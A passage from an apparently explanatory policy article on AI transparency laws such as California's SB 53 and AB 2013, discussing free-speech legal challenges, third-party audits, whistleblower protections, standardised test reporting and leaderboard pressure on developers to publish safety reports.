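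The free-speech argument could do more damage to other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on appeal even if the company loses its own case. CAIDP, a digital policy group that supports the law, said in July on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that the appeals court would probably rule later in 2026.

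American courts are generally more willing to let a state require companies to disclose plain facts about a product than opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 the same appeals court sided with X, another of Musk's companies, against a California law that made social networks report how they moderate certain kinds of content. By that reasoning, SB 53 may be more open to legal challenge than AB 2013, because whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is partly a judgment, while the languages it supports are a plain fact. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to report which tests they ran, when, and with what scores, but not what they conclude from them.

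### Box-ticking and audits

A company can also comply with a disclosure law and tell readers almost nothing. Bommasani and colleagues want publication combined with independent checks of companies' claims, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, an approach they call "trust but verify". The American Enterprise Institute, which is usually wary of regulation, also considers required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

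SB 53 includes only some of the checks. Companies may not punish staff for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection from punishment covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who notices a skipped test while working on something else has to rely on more general laws. SB 53 also doesn't require an audit. A company must state how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but it may lawfully report that they took no part.

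Brundage and colleagues propose to fill this gap with four levels of audit. The first matches the best current practice, in which the auditor mainly examines one system and relies heavily on what the company says about it. They recommend that the leading developers soon adopt the second level, in which auditors see more private information and examine the whole company, including its internal models. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

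Audits suit this subject because an auditor can see things a system card's reader can't, such as test dates and results the company left out. But the company usually pays the auditor and could choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a public body to supervise the auditors. They also want an audit's findings to expire when the model changes. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain business from the plan. This is a reason to set up the supervising body first, but not to reject the plan.

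### Reporting standards and leaderboards

An easier remedy is to standardise how companies describe their tests. A few missing facts caused much of the confusion over Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro. A standard could require the exact version, the tools, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, who ran the test and when. STREAM, a 2025 proposal, lists similar details for tests in chemistry and biology. None of these facts would help anyone build a weapon or copy a model, so neither security nor trade secrecy is a good reason to omit them. SB 53 already requires a summary of each assessment, so a small amendment would be enough to require these facts too.

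Leaderboards could press developers that no law covers to publish safety reports. Arena and Artificial Analysis could decline to rank a model, or mark its score as provisional, until its developer publishes one. This would apply to Chinese companies, small developers and models below the computing thresholds, and a developer that didn't publish would lose the record. Arena could reuse the provisional label it planned for heavy private testing.

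A leaderboard that required a safety report would have to specify what the report contains. Nearly all the popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues studied had a model card, so a rule that required only a card would exclude almost none of them. The researchers offer a template for a "safety card" that covers the model's origins, how its developer trained it to behave safely and how it performed in safety tests. A leaderboard could adopt a similar template without judging whether the results were good.

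Leaderboard operators may not want to exclude undocumented models. A ranking that leaves out a famous model is less useful to visitors, and a developer can move to a competing leaderboard that has no such rule. Like AI companies, though on a smaller scale, each operator would find it easier to be strict if the others were too. Operators would lose much less by marking undocumented models than by excluding them, because visitors would still find every model in the list.
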